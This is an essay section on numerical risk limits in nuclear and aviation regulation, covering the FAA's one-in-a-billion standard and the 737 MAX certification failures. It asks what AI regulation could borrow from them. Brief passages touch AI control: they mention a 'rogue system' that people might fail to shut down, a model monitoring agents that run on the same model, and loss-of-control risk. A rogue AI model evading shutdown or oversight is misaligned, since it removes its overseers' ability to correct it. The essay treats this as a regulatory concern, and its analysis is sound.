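### How far the comparison with AI goes

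At a discussion organized by AISI and the OECD during the AI Action Summit, some participants objected, much as the Frontier Model Forum does, that AI is too new for precise risk limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss such limits. The history partly supports this reply, because Rasmussen's team produced a useful study before any commercial reactor of the kind it examined had melted down.

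But that team knew how the plants worked and had records of how often their parts failed. A plant also keeps much the same design for decades, so its owner can correct the risk model as evidence comes in. AI developers don't have failure rates for the parts of an AI model that determine its aims, and they may replace the AI model within months.

The NRC also has a licensing authority that AI regulators lack. The owner of a nuclear plant has to justify its risk study and wait for the NRC's approval before making certain changes. An AI developer can usually continue unless someone else proves that it should stop, so development tends to continue when the risk is uncertain.

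An AI regulator with similar authority could replace the running rule's single limit with bands. Below an estimate of 1 percent, developers might only have to do a fixed minimum of safety research. Between 1 and 20 percent, outside experts would review whether that minimum was enough. Above 20 percent, a developer would have to shift research toward safety unless it could convince the regulator that another measure would reduce the risk more. These numbers are illustrative. A small error in an estimate near 20 percent would matter less than it would under a single limit, because developers just below 20 percent would already face a review.

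## Numerical risk limits in aviation

Aviation regulators set a limit for each dangerous failure separately, whereas nuclear regulators compare a reactor's total risk of core damage with a limit. In the United States, a failure that would keep an airliner from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. The model's history shows that an estimate can be wrong, and that officials can fail to act in time on an alarming one.

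### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators laid the basis for the limit in the 1960s, when they were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains their reasoning. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10 percent of accidents to the design of the aircraft's systems. Those systems should therefore cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. Checking that all possible failures together stayed below this total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

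1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

These inputs are rough. The trade magazine Vertical derives the same limit from four accidents per million hours by requiring new aircraft to be safer than old ones. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each at the limit, they would cause one accident per million hours, which was the rate from all causes when the British regulators began. The FAA adopted the limit in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed under its guidance have been acceptably safe. That record justifies the limit better than the original calculation does.

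An AI regulator could divide a total in the same way. If it tolerated a combined 1 percent risk of catastrophe from three developers over three years, and each developer's systems had ten routes to catastrophe, each route would get about 0.03 percent. But the British regulators could take their starting rate from real accidents, while AI has no such record and nobody can count the routes. Participants in the AISI and OECD discussion at the AI Action Summit also warned that a precise limit can hide the value judgment behind it.

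### What the rule requires

The regulation itself contains no such number. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest version, requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. The numbers are in the guidance, which is not binding:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
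|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The limits are approximate, so a calculated rate of three in a billion can count as "on the order of" one in a billion. But a calculated rate within the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The regulation also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer can't meet this requirement by arguing that the failure is very unlikely.

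### Arguing for a rate that nobody can observe

A manufacturer would have to run a system for 3 billion hours without a particular failure to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure happens less than once in a billion hours. This would take one test rig about 340,000 years. Engineers instead list the ways each function could fail, classify them by severity, and calculate the rates of the worst ones from the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure.

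In one of the FAA's examples, a disaster requires two failures. The first occurs once in 10 million hours and takes effect immediately. The second occurs once in 250,000 hours, but nobody notices it until a check done every 1,000 hours. On a 2.5-hour flight, the chance of the first is 2.5 in 10 million, and the chance that the second is present is up to 4 in 1,000. Multiplying them gives one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per hour.

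This is within the limit, but the design still does not comply. A hidden failure like this leaves the aircraft one more failure away from disaster, so the 2024 regulation allows at most a 1 in 1,000 probability that it is present. The manufacturer could comply by checking for it every 250 hours.

As with a reactor's backup generators, multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look separately for shared causes of failure, including equipment installed too close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

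Failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent count as a single failure. An AI regulator could adopt this principle without estimating any probability. A developer that used the same model to both run and monitor its AI agents would have to change the design, no matter how rare a shared flaw seemed.

### Software without a failure probability

Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur, so a second copy of the same program offers no protection against it. The FAA's guidance treats such mistakes as possible causes of failures, not as failures themselves, and applies its probability limits only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". Testing can't rule out these mistakes either, because a complex system may have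 too many possible states to try them all.

Manufacturers of complex systems instead follow development standards, such as DO-178 for software. They write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are correct and complete, and verify that the finished system meets them. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. The process is meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. When engineers calculate that a computerized system will fail less than once in a billion hours, the calculation mainly covers its hardware.

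This precedent is more relevant to AI than the billion-hour limit. It shows that a regulator can approve software that lives depend on without claiming to know the probability that it contains a fatal mistake. But the method requires a statement of what each part of the software should do, and AI developers have no such statement. They train a model on data instead of writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can check its billions of parameters against a list of requirements.

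Standards for AI could still cover what developers do, such as securing and testing models and investigating incidents, and could become stricter as models become more capable. This would suit people who want a measurable trigger, because the required work would depend on a model's capabilities rather than on a forecast. However, decades of flights show that aviation's standards work, while AI developers would follow theirs for years before anyone had comparable evidence.

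### How the 737 MAX passed

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

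Part of the error came from Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. Its guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will correct a failure if they can recognize it and correct it without excessive workload. This assumption can put the failure in a less severe class, with a much looser limit on its probability.

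Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 200,000 hours of flight. If pilots always correct the problem, the fault might count as "major", and the design would meet the limit of once in 100,000 hours. If one crew in a hundred fails to correct it, the aircraft will crash once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. In this invented example, whether the design is acceptable depends on an assumption about pilots that has no probability attached.

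*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the two crashes partly to faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond. Good Morning America reported the committee's preliminary finding that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. In both crashes the pilots faced several alarms at once, and the pilot manual didn't mention MCAS.

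A single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. In guidance still current when the MAX was certified, the FAA (1988) told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, and to ensure that such a failure would not prevent a safe landing. If Boeing and the FAA had treated a false activation as potentially catastrophic, they would have had to reject the single-sensor design, with no need to calculate a failure rate. The rule was sound, but whether it applied depended on how severe they judged a false activation to be, and they underestimated the severity.

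The FAA also knew too little about MCAS. The inspector general found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents on changes that made MCAS much more powerful, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that FAA engineers didn't fully understand the system until after the first crash.

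The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, and the House committee concluded that Boeing had too much influence over the FAA. This supports Karpf's fear that evaluators embedded in an AI company may lose their independence. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record, so delegation hasn't made flying dangerous in general. The MAX case is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that a regulator can't correct a company's estimate if the company doesn't tell it how the product has changed.

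In 2020, Congress told the FAA to emphasize clearer documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots are assumed to respond, and the 2024 guidance does so. AI risk models contain a similar assumption when they include the chance that people will notice a rogue system and shut it down. A developer that assumes its staff will always respond in time can make almost any failure look harmless.

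### The estimate after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged could lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, according to Good Morning America. If 4,000 aircraft each flew 2,800 hours a year, the fleet would fly about 500 million hours in that time. A failure exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit would then cause half a crash on average, so the FAA's projection was about 30 times the limit.

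The aircraft still kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first. The inspector general found in a later review, described by HSToday, that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual process for assessing risk. That process evidently allowed officials to receive such a projection and leave the aircraft in service.

The same estimate can support opposite decisions. Fifteen crashes in 45 years sounds intolerable, but if they were spread evenly, there would be one every three years and about a 15 percent chance of one during the six months that a fix might take. That chance would be lower at first, because the fleet was still growing. An official could therefore decide that warning pilots was enough for the time being. The second crash suggests that the estimate was too low, though a single crash is weak evidence.

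If the FAA had committed in advance to grounding any aircraft for which it projected more than one further fatal crash without a fix, the projection would have been 15 times the limit. Even a large error in the estimate wouldn't have changed the decision. Without such a commitment, officials had to decide how much risk to accept when airlines were already flying the aircraft and grounding it would have been very expensive.

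A rule like this also needs a deadline for the estimate. Another FAA report on the first accident was still in management review when the second aircraft crashed, according to Gates. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* recounts that even after the second crash, the FAA waited for more detailed data before grounding the fleet. The review also criticized decade-old risk assessment guidance and a lack of measurable data on how crews behave. Better data would have helped, but the fleet kept flying while the FAA waited for it. A trigger could specify in advance what happens if the estimate is late or the evidence is poor, such as grounding the aircraft until the analysis is finished.

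### Aviation as a model for AI regulation

In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes modeling AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. Third parties would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei thinks AI is best compared to cars, airplanes and drugs at present, but that powerful AI may later be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

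The objection raised at the AISI and OECD discussion, that AI is too new for precise risk limits, applies to aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as much as to nuclear limits. The history of aviation's limit supports this objection, because the limit is credible as a result of a long safety record.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to Amodei's proposal, which uses the FAA's tests and its power to refuse approval but not its numerical risk limit. The other aviation rules that don't depend on a number would also suit AI. A regulator could classify possible harms by severity, reject designs in which one failure leads to catastrophe, and reassess a model after every significant change. In aviation, such a reassessment might have exposed the problem with MCAS.

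The comparison is weaker in two other ways. An AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, whereas an airliner can't kill passengers before it enters service. The FAA could also learn from one crash and ground the remaining aircraft. An AI regulator couldn't wait to learn from a catastrophe that killed a million people, so it would have to act on smaller incidents and forecasts.

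The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay allows for this to some extent. An agency could act on a finding of significant risk even if no harm had occurred. The finding could come from the developer's own risk assessment or from an outside evaluator, and the framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to companies at random so that companies can't choose lenient ones. But it doesn't define how large a risk must be to count as significant.

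Under the framework, the agency also "may", but need not, pursue fines or a ban on further releases after such a finding. Officials who received an alarming finding would therefore be as free to wait as the FAA was in the months between the two crashes. The summit discussion also ended with the question of what should happen when someone crosses a threshold. A law could remove most of the officials' freedom to wait by requiring the agency to restrict the model within a fixed number of days, unless the developer showed that it had corrected the problem.
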